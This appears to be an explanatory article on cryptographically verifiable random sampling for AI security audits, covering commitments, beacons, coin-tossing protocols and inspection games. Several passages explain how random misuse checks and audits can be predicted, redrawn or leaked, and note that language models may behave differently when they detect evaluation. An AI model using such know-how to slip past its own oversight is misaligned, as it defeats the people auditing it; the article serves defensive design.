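# Commit-verified randomisation in AI security: random defensive choices that can be checked afterwards

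## Random defensive choices and cryptographic commitments

Commit-verified randomisation is a way to make random security choices that nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short published values that fix a piece of information without revealing it. The defender, the party that inspects, filters or tests at random, first commits to some information. A random value that the defender could not have foreseen then becomes available, and a rule announced in advance turns it into a decision. Later the defender reveals the information, and outsiders repeat the calculation to check the decision.

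"Commit-verified randomisation" is only a descriptive label. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the term "commit-then-sample", as does *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language-model computations run on other people's machines. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a "commit-reveal" audit. Another common name is "publicly verifiable sampling".

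Suppose an AI company answers requests from the public and sends a random 5% of them to a second, costly check, in which a slower model or a human reviewer looks for misuse that the ordinary filter missed. The company must keep the selection secret in advance, because a user who knew which requests would be checked could send harmful ones through the other 95%. It must also be able to show later that it chose the 5% at random, rather than picking the requests that were cheapest to review or leaving out those that would have embarrassed it. These requirements conflict, because publishing the list in advance would prove that the company stuck to it but let users avoid the check, while keeping everything private would force the public to take the company's word.

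Ed Felten described a similar case in *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a Princeton CITP blog post about an airport checkpoint that picks 5% of passengers for an enhanced search. Passengers should find out only on arrival whether they will be searched, and they check the next day whether the agency chose honestly, so the method detects a dishonest choice but does not prevent it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues extended the idea in a 2017 law-review article, also called *Accountable Algorithms*. They add that the operator of a lottery must not be able to predict the outcome either, since it could then put its favourites in the winning places.

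### How an ordinary random choice fails

If the company simply calls its programming language's random-number function for each request and logs the result, an adversary can "audit away" the randomness by studying the system until they can predict its choices. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that programs that sample have long used the time of day as the starting value for their random numbers. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so someone who has read the code and can tell which requests went to the slow check can try every starting second on a laptop. About a hundred observed outcomes would normally be enough to identify the right one, and the attacker can then compute every later choice. A leaked log or configuration file lets the attacker do this faster.

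The other way to defeat an audit is to delete an unwelcome draw from the record and draw again. An insider or an intruder can rewrite the logs, which are ordinary files, and can rerun the program that draws the random numbers any number of times. Suppose a day's traffic contains fifty requests that would embarrass the company. A random 5% sample misses all fifty with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so it takes about thirteen draws on average to get a sample with none of them. A computer can make thirteen draws in far less than a second. The remaining log could have come from a single honest draw, so an auditor cannot detect the substitution from it, even with full access to the source code, inputs and results.

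Different people have reason to worry about each of these, and the defender is not always the honest party.

| Party under suspicion | Who distrusts it | What it could do with an uncommitted random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | The provider and its other users | Work out the generator's state from code, logs or observed outcomes, and send harmful requests only when no check is due |
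| Insider | The provider's management, its customers | Read the coming choices and pass them on; rerun the draw; edit the log |
| Audited provider | Customers, auditors, regulators | Choose a convenient sample and call it chance; behave well only on the items under inspection; replace data once the sample is known |
| Auditor | The provider, the public | Pick damaging or harmless items to order; swap the sample after seeing the results; warn the provider in advance |

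### Hash functions and commitments

The basic tool against all this is the hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, its digest. The same message always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a digest that looks unrelated. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, produces a 32-byte digest. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists three tasks that an approved function must make infeasible: finding any two messages with the same digest (a collision), finding a message that fits a given digest (a preimage), and finding a second message with the same digest as a given message. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits for collisions and 256 bits for preimages, which means roughly 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ steps. Collisions take less work to find because the searcher may match any digest with any other, and the number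 of pairs grows with the square of the number of digests.

A commitment adds two ingredients to the message:

c = H(tag, salt, message)

The salt is a secret random string, fresh for every commitment. The tag is a fixed label for the purpose of the hash, so that nobody can pass off a digest from one part of a system as one from another. The company commits by publishing c. To open the commitment, it publishes the salt and the message, so anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches c. Karamuk and colleagues use this form of commitment, with SHA-256 and 32-byte salts, in NoCherry, their protocol for showing that a sample from a private dataset is random.

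A commitment needs two properties. The first is *binding*, which means that no feasible computation can produce a value c together with two valid openings to different messages. For the hash construction, two such openings would be two inputs with the same digest, so binding follows from collision resistance, provided that each input can be split into salt and message in only one way. If salts could vary in length, the salt "ab" with the message "cd" and the salt "abc" with the message "d" would both give the input "abcd", and one digest would open to both messages. Fixing the salt length prevents this.

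*Hiding* is defined by a game. An observer names two messages. The committer flips a fair coin to choose one, commits to it with a fresh salt, and hands over the commitment c. The commitment is hiding if no feasible computation lets the observer identify the chosen message with a probability noticeably above one half. Collision resistance does not guarantee this, since a function without collisions could still leak part of its input. Karamuk and colleagues therefore separately assume that salted SHA-256 acts like a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random string for each new input. Under this assumption, an observer who has not guessed the salt learns nothing from c.

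Machine-learning papers define binding differently, and the difference can matter. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses commitments to watermark neural networks. Its definition covers a commitment that someone made honestly to a random message and that an adversary then tries to open to a different one. A defender under suspicion has more freedom, because it can prepare both messages before it publishes anything. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires that nobody can feasibly open one commitment to two messages. The requirement is there to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then deploying another.

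deVadoss proposes an audit that uses both properties. Language models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being evaluated, so the auditor picks a random subset of the coming live requests, commits to it before the first one arrives, and reveals it afterwards. Hiding keeps the system from knowing which answers will be counted, and binding keeps the auditor from changing the subset once the results are in. The proof that the resulting failure rate is unbiased assumes that the auditor drew the subset uniformly. A provider that doesn't trust the auditor to do this would want some of the randomness to come from another source.

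### Why the salt matters

If the company commits to one word, "check" or "skip", for every request and leaves out the salt, an attacker can hash both words and see which result matches the published value. The attack requires no weakness in SHA-256, because there are only two messages to try. The same attack opens an unsalted commitment to a four-digit number in at most 10,000 guesses.

In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised auditing of AI services, auditors vote Pass or Fail. To keep them from copying the majority, each auditor first publishes a hash of their vote combined with a random salt, and reveals the vote only after the period for committing has closed. Without the salt, anyone could work out a vote as soon as its hash appeared by hashing both options and comparing.

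With a 32-byte salt, the attacker has to guess the salt along with the word. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, about 10⁷⁷, and a machine that tried 10²⁴ of them every second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. The company has to draw a new salt for each commitment. If it used one salt for the whole day, all "check" commitments would be identical, and opening any commitment would reveal the salt, so an attacker could work out each of the others in at most two guesses. NoCherry draws a separate salt for each item in the dataset. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing a provider that fine-tunes a language model for a customer, the provider draws a 256-bit salt for the record of each training step.

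### Why no commitment is perfect on both sides

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, where "perfectly" means against someone with unlimited computing power. If c hides its message perfectly, it must be equally likely to result from committing to "skip" or to "check". Otherwise, an observer with unlimited computing power could list all the openings and learn something about the message. So c has an opening to each word, and a committer with unlimited computing power can find both.

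Designers can choose whether hiding or binding is unconditional. Pedersen commitments, which use arithmetic in a mathematical group instead of a hash, hide perfectly but bind only as long as the discrete logarithm problem stays hard. In the hash construction, both hiding and binding are only computationally secure. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function and salts are 32 bytes long, there is about a 63% chance that c can be opened to any one other message, but nobody has a feasible way to find such an opening.

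The assumption behind a commitment is of some practical concern at the end of 2026. In a joint statement that December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One of these standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built on hashes, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, so the statement is indirect evidence that the common hash functions remain secure. A cautious designer can also use a longer digest. CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's suite of quantum-resistant algorithms, uses SHA-384 or SHA-512 as its hash, according to conference slides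 by Stern (2026). These raise collision resistance from 128 bits to 192 or 256.

### Seeds, pseudorandom functions and Merkle roots

A company that handles a million requests a day can compute all its random choices from one short random value, the seed, and commit to the seed instead of to each choice. *Accountable Algorithms* recommends this for any software that makes random choices, because anyone who has the seed can replay the whole run, and only the seed needs protection from tampering.

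The company computes each choice with a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key (here the seed, or something computed from it) and an input, and returns a number. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, even given the outputs for many chosen inputs. The usual example is HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of hashing with a key. The company feeds in a request's identifier and sends the request to the second check if the result lies in the lowest 5% of the possible range. The function can be public, because studying the full design and watching a thousand requests go through doesn't help an attacker predict whether the next one will be checked.

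This protection does not work against anyone who holds the key. The company and any employee with access to the key can compute every choice in advance, so they must not be able to choose the identifiers. Karamuk and colleagues face an extreme version of this problem, because their key is a public random value that everyone eventually sees. They assume only that the outputs look random for inputs that the data holder fixed before the key existed.

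Sometimes the company needs to commit to a long list, such as its record of the day's requests and what it did with each. A Merkle root commits to the whole list in a single hash. The company hashes each entry with its own salt, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. To open one entry, it reveals the entry, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a million entries, this takes 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes. The other entries stay hidden only because of the salts. The first neighbouring hash is made from somebody else's entry, and without a salt the verifier could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

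In a reply to a reader, Felten suggested the same structure for a secret list of passengers whom the airport always searches. The agency publishes the root and can later show whether a person was on the list by revealing one path through the tree. NoCherry uses a simpler method and hands over the whole list of salted hashes. At 67 bytes per item, a list of 100,000 items takes 6.7 megabytes, while a root takes 32 bytes.

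### From commitment to check

Put together for the 5% check, and following the airport scheme from Princeton CITP, the procedure has six steps.

1. **Commit.** Before the day's first request, the company picks a secret value R and a salt, and publishes c = H(tag, salt, R) along with the selection rule and the 5% rate.
2. **Draw.** A public source then produces a random value Q. Felten has officials roll dice in front of the public; online, a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule, can take their place.
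3. **Derive.** The company combines R and Q into the day's key K (Felten adds them together) and applies the pseudorandom function to each request's identifier.
4. **Act.** It sends the selected requests to the second check, and at the end of the day publishes the Merkle root of its record.
5. **Open.** It publishes R and the salt.
6. **Check.** Anyone can confirm that R fits c and compute K. A user can then work out whether a particular request should have gone to the second check, and compare the answer with the company's opened record.

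The key needs both values because Q makes the choice fair and R keeps it secret. If the key were just R, the company could try many values before committing and keep one that suited it. If the key were just Q, any attacker could compute the day's choices as soon as the dice were rolled. As Felten told a reader, R does not have to be random for the choice to be fair, because the dice are random. R still has to be hard to guess so that the choices stay secret.

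A real provider would probably also send every request that triggers a secret warning rule to the second check. An earlier post in the same series, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, considers the airport equivalent, where the agency searches everyone on its list and 5% of other passengers. Passengers should be able to confirm that they were correctly selected without learning whether they are on the list. Felten wrote that this is possible but requires more cryptography than the six steps use.

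Audits of AI companies often need no secret R, because the party to be surprised is the one that commits. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying model training, the provider first posts Merkle roots for the final model and for intermediate states of the training run. The audit seed is a hash of a tag, those roots and a public random value that becomes available only after the roots are posted. The seed determines which stretches of the run the auditors recompute, and by then the provider can no longer repair them. The auditors need to recompute because a matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since the commitment. *ReplayAudit* warns that it does not show that the provider carried out the training the record describes. Similarly, in the 5% example, all the openings could be valid even if a second check never took place.

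A committer can also refuse to open a commitment, or can have published a random string that never had an opening. Observers can then tell that something is wrong, but not whether the missing contents were nonsense or something embarrassing, as Kroll and colleagues note in *Accountable Algorithms*. A commitment by itself does not prevent this. Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid the situation with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data. A committer can use such a proof to show that a committed rule, applied to committed inputs, gave the committed outcome, without opening any of the three commitments. The rules around a protocol can also penalise a committer who fails to open. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests that an oversight body assume the worst about the missing contents, much as American courts may do with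 a litigant who destroys evidence. NoCherry counts any selected item without a valid opening as a failed audit. In *TRUST*, auditors put up a deposit and lose it for the round if they commit to a vote and then do not reveal it.

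## What unpredictability is worth to a defender

The 5% check depends on two kinds of commitment. A cryptographic commitment locks a value and keeps it hidden until the defender opens it. In game theory, a player commits by binding itself to a course of action that the other player sees before responding. Economists call games played in this order Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output one after the other. In security, the defender is the leader, who commits first, and the adversary is the follower, who responds.

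The leader can also announce a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The AI company does this when it publishes its 5% rate, and it commits in the cryptographic sense when it publishes the hash of its secret value. Adversaries learn from the rate how likely a check is, but they can't work out which requests will be checked without the secret value.

### The value of a hidden draw

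*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show what each kind of announcement is worth. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does (1 rather than 0, or 3 rather than 2). The follower can work this out and picks Left, so the leader gets 1. Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

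If the leader can commit to Down first, the follower picks Right and the leader gets 2. Just saying "Down" would not help, because the leader could get 1 more by switching to Up, and the follower would expect that.

Now suppose the leader announces that it will play Up with probability p and Down with probability 1 − p. The follower's expected payoff is p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it picks Right as long as p is below one half. The leader's average payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half.

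The leader's gain above 2 depends on the follower not seeing the draw. A follower who sees it answers Up with Left, which gives the leader 1, and Down with Right, which gives the leader 2. The leader's average is then 2 − p, or 1.51 at p = 0.49, which is less than the 2 it would get by announcing Down. If the follower sees a fraction s of the draws before choosing, the average is 2 + p(1 − 2s), so mixing gains the leader nothing once half of the draws leak.

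*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for sensors that guard a network. In its smallest example, the defender has one perfect sensor for two routes, and the attacker can attack either route or both. The defender loses 1 for each attack that gets through and gains 1 for each attack the sensor catches. If the attacker knows where the sensor is, they attack only the other route, and the defender loses 1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin flip, the attacker does best to attack both routes, because they gain 3 for each success and lose only 1 for each failure. The sensor then catches one attack and misses the other, so the defender's total is 0.

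Publishing the probabilities never hurts the leader, unlike leaking the draw. Publishing them makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Random checks are usually not zero-sum, since both sides prefer good behaviour to a violation that the defender catches.

### The check rate that deters

Suppose the defender checks with probability p. A cheat gains G if no check comes, and suffers a sanction R if one does. (R is no longer the company's secret value here.) Cheating brings (1 − p)G − pR on average, so it does not pay when

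p ≥ G / (G + R).

Karamuk and colleagues use this inequality to calculate how large a sanction each sampling rate requires. At p = 0.10 the sanction has to be at least nine times the gain, and at p = 0.05 at least nineteen times. If an AI company's only sanction is to close an account that costs $20 to replace, checking 10% of requests deters only misuse worth less than about $2.22 per request. Here p is the chance of catching a violation, which can be lower than the chance of checking it. If reviewers recognise four out of five cases of misuse, a 10% check rate gives p = 0.08, and the sanction has to be at least 11.5 times the gain.

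A leak lowers p in the same way. Suppose an audited company learns of half the coming checks, repairs the items they cover, and keeps its gain. Those checks then catch nothing, so the effective rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the necessary sanction rises from nine to nineteen times the gain. The leak does more damage if it also shows which items will not be checked. An adversary who knows, for half of all requests, whether each will be checked can put every harmful request where no check is due, and then no sanction is large enough to deter it.

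Redrawing does comparable damage. Suppose one honest draw would catch a dishonest company with probability 0.10. If the company secretly makes two draws and shows the better one, it is caught only when both would have caught it. That happens with probability 0.01, so the sanction would have to be 99 times the gain to deter cheating.

The inequality assumes that the cheat's alternative is to get nothing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds an honest alternative. In its running example, an applicant can get a loan by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by misreporting assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being approved. With a 5% check rate, misreporting costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 in expectation, so the applicant lies. With a 40% rate it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The break-even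 rate is 20%.

Applicants respond only to the product of the detection rate and the penalty, so a lender could deter gaming as well with rare checks and harsh penalties as with frequent checks and mild ones. But checks sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers severe penalties with few checks if it does not bear the harm of false accusations, while a social planner prefers milder penalties with more checks. In their model, welfare is highest when the audit is just strong enough to deter gaming.

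### Why the inspector should commit

If everybody behaves, an inspector who decides each day whether to check will stop checking, because it wastes money when there is no cheating to catch. Cheating then becomes worthwhile again.

Suppose an inspector loses 1 by making a check, which prevents any harm, and 20 from an unchecked violation, while the sanction is nine times the violator's gain. If neither side can commit, in equilibrium the inspector checks 10% of the time and the other side violates 5% of the time. The inspector loses 1 per period on average. If the inspector instead commits to checking 10% of the time, or slightly more, the violations stop and the average loss falls to 0.1, all from the checks. Von Stengel (2016) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that, in general, a committed inspector checks at the same rate as before, but the other side now obeys the rules.

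Without commitment, harsher penalties do not reduce violations in this game. The 5% violation rate leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking, so it depends only on the inspector's costs. Raising the sanction from nine to nineteen times the gain halves the check rate, and violations stay at 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model of AI oversight with a solver and an auditor. There, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate, while the probability of aligned behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

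In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections, which the other side can count. With one inspection for three periods and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, the inspector should pick the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Once the inspection is used, the other side can violate in every remaining period without risk. An AI company would have the same problem if it promised exactly 50 checks per thousand requests and users could tell when it had checked them. Deciding at random, independently for each request, whether to check it avoids this because users can't use past checks to predict future ones.

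### Airport patrols and reputation

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a Stackelberg game to plan patrols. Their program, ARMOR, randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes it as probably the first deployed use of game theory to make operational security recommendations. Airport safety experts supplied the payoffs, which they ultimately tied to how many people an attack could kill.

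Other agencies followed, as *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used the IRIS program since 2009 to assign marshals to flights, and the Coast Guard uses PROTECT to schedule patrols in ports such as Boston and New York. TRUSTS schedules patrols on the Los Angeles Metro, partly to combat fare evasion.

The evidence that these programs deter anyone is thin, mainly because attacks on airports are rare. Internal evaluations persuaded the Los Angeles police to keep ARMOR for another ten years. Fare evasion is common enough to measure, and the TRUSTS researchers ran controlled experiments on the Metro. *Human-Agent Decision-making* calls these experiments the largest field evaluation of security games.

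All of these systems assume that attackers know the probabilities and believe them. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) sets out the usual justification, which is reputation. The defender has to act every day, while the attacker can watch for weeks before acting once, and so learns how often each patrol appears. The defender would lose this reputation by drifting towards whatever is convenient on the day.

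Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, doubt that attackers always observe the defender's strategy, because surveillance takes resources and undercover officers are hard to spot. They prove that in many security games this doesn't affect the defender's choice, because the best randomised strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who can't observe it. This holds if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, as in the Los Angeles airport game. The result can fail if an attacker can strike several targets at once, as someone sending thousands of requests to an AI model plausibly can.

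### Verification in place of reputation

A more basic limit is that nobody can build a reputation for behaviour that others cannot see. In Conitzer's example, a leader with four actions can get a payoff of 6.5 by announcing the right mixture if every action is visible, but gets only 2 if none are. If the follower can tell only which of two pairs the action came from, the leader can get at most 3.5, because the follower expects the leader to play whichever action in each pair suits the leader best.

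An AI company's users see only the answer, not whether the company ran the second check on their traffic. The company could announce that it checks 5% of traffic, check only 1%, and save most of the cost, and neither its users nor its adversaries could tell by watching.

Von Stengel's committed inspector uses a "roulette wheel", or some other device, that triggers an inspection with a verifiable probability. A cryptographic commitment combined with a public random draw, as in the six steps of the 5% check, can serve as this device. Verification takes much less time than building a reputation. Even if users could see every check, they would need to observe roughly 300 requests to tell a 5% rate from a 2.5% rate with reasonable confidence. With the opened values from a single day, they can read the selection rule's exact rate.

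Conitzer analyses a related setup in which a trusted mediator privately tells the leader what to play and publishes the instruction after the round. The follower can then compare the instruction with the leader's visible action, but cannot detect a deviation that looks the same from outside. The 5% check has the same limitation, since valid openings do not prove that any review took place.

The company also still depends partly on its reputation, because adversaries have to decide before it opens its commitment. They must believe that it would rather follow the rule than be publicly exposed the next day for breaking it. That is easier to believe than an unsupported claim about a rate they can't observe, provided that exposure would hurt the company more than skipping checks would help it.

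### Imperfect observers and ties

The best mixture in Conitzer's two-by-two game leaves the follower exactly indifferent between Left and Right, which makes it fragile. Suppose the leader plays Up half the time and the follower estimates that probability from an odd number of past draws. Half the time, the follower will have seen Up more often than Down, so it picks Left and the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. The leader's average is 1.5, less than it could get by announcing Down.

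More observations do not solve this, because when the true probability is exactly one half, an estimate of it is as likely to be too high as too low. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove that the loss persists however many draws the follower sees, for games in which the leader has two actions, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff jumps at that commitment. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the textbook commitment did much worse on average than it should in theory.

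Their remedy is to shift the probabilities slightly towards the side where the follower clearly prefers the reply the leader wants. If the leader plays Up only 40% of the time, a follower who has seen 100 draws chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time, and the leader's average payoff is about 2.37. The more draws the follower has seen, the smaller the shift can be. Publishing a rate that outsiders can verify removes most of the problem, because the follower no longer has to estimate it.

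Even a follower who knows the exact probabilities can break a tie against the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment unstable if the follower has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. They fix the follower's payoffs, draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, and prove that with probability 1 the leader has a unique best commitment, which is either a single action or an unstable mixture. If it is a mixture, it is at a corner of the region where the follower is willing to give the reply the leader wants. The follower is therefore indifferent between that reply and another, and the leader would be indifferent too only by coincidence.

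One of their examples has the same follower payoffs as Conitzer's game. If the leader's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, a mixed optimum is stable only if a − b + c − d = 0. With Conitzer's numbers the sum is −4, and the leader gets 2.5 or 0.5 depending on which of two equally good replies the follower chooses.

The same small shift answers this objection in the worked game. At p = 0.49, the follower would lose 0.02 by picking Left, and the leader gives up only 0.01. At p = 0.45, the follower would lose 0.10, and the leader gives up 0.05. Bulinski and colleagues warn against staying too close to the tie, since a follower who makes small mistakes could still do a lot of harm. The deterrence inequality needs a margin for the same reason. If the sanction is nine times the gain, a cheat breaks even on average at a 10% check rate but loses a tenth of the gain at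 11%.

Not every defender can make such a shift. Bulinski and colleagues cite earlier work on security games in which limits on the defender's resources prevent it. Air marshals, for example, have to fly tours that end where they began, so their service cannot always raise one flight's coverage slightly without changing that of others. An AI company that draws separately for each request can change its rate from 5% to 5.1% by changing one number in the published rule.

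## Where the random number comes from

Outsiders can learn from the published rule how often the AI company should run its second check and how it turns a key into decisions, but not where the key came from. When the company opens its commitment to a seed, it proves that it fixed the seed before a certain moment. However, it could have tried many seeds first and kept the one that suited it.

### Seeds of unknown origin

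A set of widely used cryptographic standards had this gap for a quarter of a century. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web, does its arithmetic on the points of a curve, and a badly chosen curve can make keys easy to break. In 2000 NIST published five curves, P-192 to P-521, with a seed for each. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the method hashes an arbitrary seed with SHA-1, an older hash function, and derives some of the curve's parameters from the output. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the curves counted as generated "verifiably at random". The seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) without an explanation, and in 2023 Valsorda announced a bounty for their origin.

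Repeating the calculation shows only that the curve was derived from the seed. The hash prevents a designer from choosing the parameters directly, but the designer can still try many seeds and inspect the resulting curves. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness in one curve out of a million, it could have found a weak curve after about a million attempts, and that curve's seed would have looked like any other. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models standard-setting as a process in which an authority submits a curve with supporting data, such as a seed, and only has to pass whatever test the public applies.

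Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated the seeds, recalled in 2015 that he had hashed a joke phrase, but he had no proof. Anthropic announced a different explanation in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an internal Claude model compared the published seeds with 34 combinations of random-number generators typical of the 1990s, on the assumption that the NSA's program had used one. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is characteristic of lrand48, a generator in the standard C libraries. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backwards to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August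 1997. Valsorda confirmed the result.

The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but does not exclude one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and if each starting second yields some 2,000 candidates, a saboteur could have searched about 63 billion seeds that all look like the output of an innocent program, more than enough to find a one-in-a-million weakness. IT之家's *Claude 当起“数字考古学家* reports that some details remain open, including why the program skipped some usable curves. The NSA could have prevented most of the suspicion by publishing its program first and starting it from a number outside its control.

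Even an honestly chosen seed can be easy to guess. The function that seeds lrand48 accepts only 32 bits, so even someone who doesn't know when the program ran has at most about 4.3 billion seeds to try, and an ordinary computer can easily try them all.

### Tossing a coin with the other side

If nobody trusts the company to choose the random number alone, the auditor can help choose it. In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum devised a protocol for two people to toss a coin over the telephone. In its modern form, the company picks a bit, 0 or 1, and commits to it. The auditor then sends its own bit. The company opens its commitment, and the result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Binding stops the company from changing its bit after seeing the auditor's, and hiding stops the auditor from adapting its bit to the company's. The result is therefore fair if at least one of them chose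 at random. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, note that Sweeney and Shamos extended the idea to any number of participants, only one of whom has to be honest.

The protocol is weakest at the end, because the company learns the result before it opens its commitment. If it doesn't like the result, it can claim that its computer crashed. If the two sides then toss again, the company gets the result it wants with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. The probability is also 3/4 if the auditor tosses a coin alone after the crash. This is usually called the last-revealer problem.

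Treating a refusal as a loss works when everyone knows which result the company wanted, which is often clear enough in an audit. But sometimes the protocol has to produce a fair bit even if one side quits, and Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that some bias is then unavoidable. In a protocol with *r* rounds, one of the two sides can always shift the result by an amount on the order of 1/*r* by quitting at the right moment.

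The proof uses the bit each side would output if the other side quit at that point. Before the first message, these two fallback bits are independent, so they agree half the time. After the last message, they always agree. The probability of agreement has to rise by one half over about 2*r* messages, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4*r*) or more. Around that message, one side holds a bit that predicts the other side's next fallback bit better than it predicts that side's current one. The side holding this bit gains an advantage by continuing if it likes the prediction and quitting if it doesn't. The bias therefore shrinks only slowly as rounds are added, and getting it down to one in a million would take roughly a hundred thousand messages or more.

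Ferreira and colleagues try to remove the problem from a blockchain lottery by making the opening optional. Each player commits to a secret, and the lottery combines the secrets of those who open with the commitment hashes of those who don't. The lottery therefore always finishes, but the last player can still choose between a total that includes their secret and one that includes its hash. To remove the benefit of that choice, the lottery adds the hash of a block that doesn't exist yet when the player has to decide. This shifts the risk to whoever produces that block, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that a block producer with enough influence could leave out some of the openings or try to manipulate the block's hash.

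### Public beacons

Cleve's bound applies when half or more of the participants may be dishonest. If most are honest, they can finish the draw even if the others quit. The drand beacon, run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, works on this principle. Its quicknet network, which Karamuk and colleagues use, publishes a value every three seconds.

The nodes first generate a joint key, and each holds only a share of it. In each round, every node signs the round number with its share. Anyone who collects enough of these partial signatures can combine them into one complete signature, whose hash is the random value. drand uses BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. For a given public key and message, there is exactly one valid BLS signature, whichever nodes took part, so a node can't change the value by withholding its partial signature.

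The threshold, the number of nodes needed to produce a random value, must be more than half of all the nodes. According to drand's *Security Model*, attackers learn nothing about future values until they corrupt that many nodes, when they can compute every future value but still can't change any.

For an audit, knowing the value early is nearly as bad as being able to choose it. If a company knows the beacon value before it commits to its records, it can try different versions of the commitment, with new salts or a different order, until the sample misses what it wants to hide. If each sample has a 90% chance of catching the company, this takes ten attempts on average. drand's operators therefore periodically replace all the shares without changing the joint key, so that an attacker can't collect enough shares over several years to compute values early.

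A less powerful attacker can sometimes learn the value shortly before everyone else. Suppose there are 21 nodes and the threshold is 11. An attacker who runs one node and knocks ten others offline leaves ten honest nodes, one short of the threshold. Those nodes send their partial signatures to the attacker, who can complete the value and withhold it for a while. The value is still the right one for that round, so the damage depends on the audit's rules. If the rules switch to the next round when a value is late, the attacker can compute the late value and release it only if it is convenient, which brings back the last-revealer problem. An audit should therefore name one round in advance and wait for it, however long it takes.

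NIST's beacon has one operator. It is designed to publish a signed 512-bit value every minute, and each record contains a hash of earlier ones so that NIST can't change past values unnoticed. Users still have to trust NIST not to choose a value or reveal it early. An auditor can hash a NIST value together with a drand value from a later round, so that NIST has to choose its value without knowing drand's. If NIST published last, it could try many values and pick one that gave a hash it wanted.

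### One key holder, one valid output

A single party can get the same uniqueness from a verifiable random function (VRF), a keyed function with exactly one valid output for each input. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output and a proof that it is correct, but anyone with the public key can check the proof. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced VRFs in 1999.

In a common construction, the holder picks a secret number *x* and publishes *Y* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can hash an input *m* to another point *P* on the curve. The holder computes *xP* and adds a zero-knowledge proof that *xP* was computed with the same *x* as *Y*. The output is the hash of *xP*. Only one *x* fits the published *Y*, so the holder can't produce a second valid output for the same input. To everyone else, the output looks random until the holder reveals it.

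Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of Algorand, a blockchain that uses a VRF to select committee members in secret, and Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchain programs and also sells random values with proofs.

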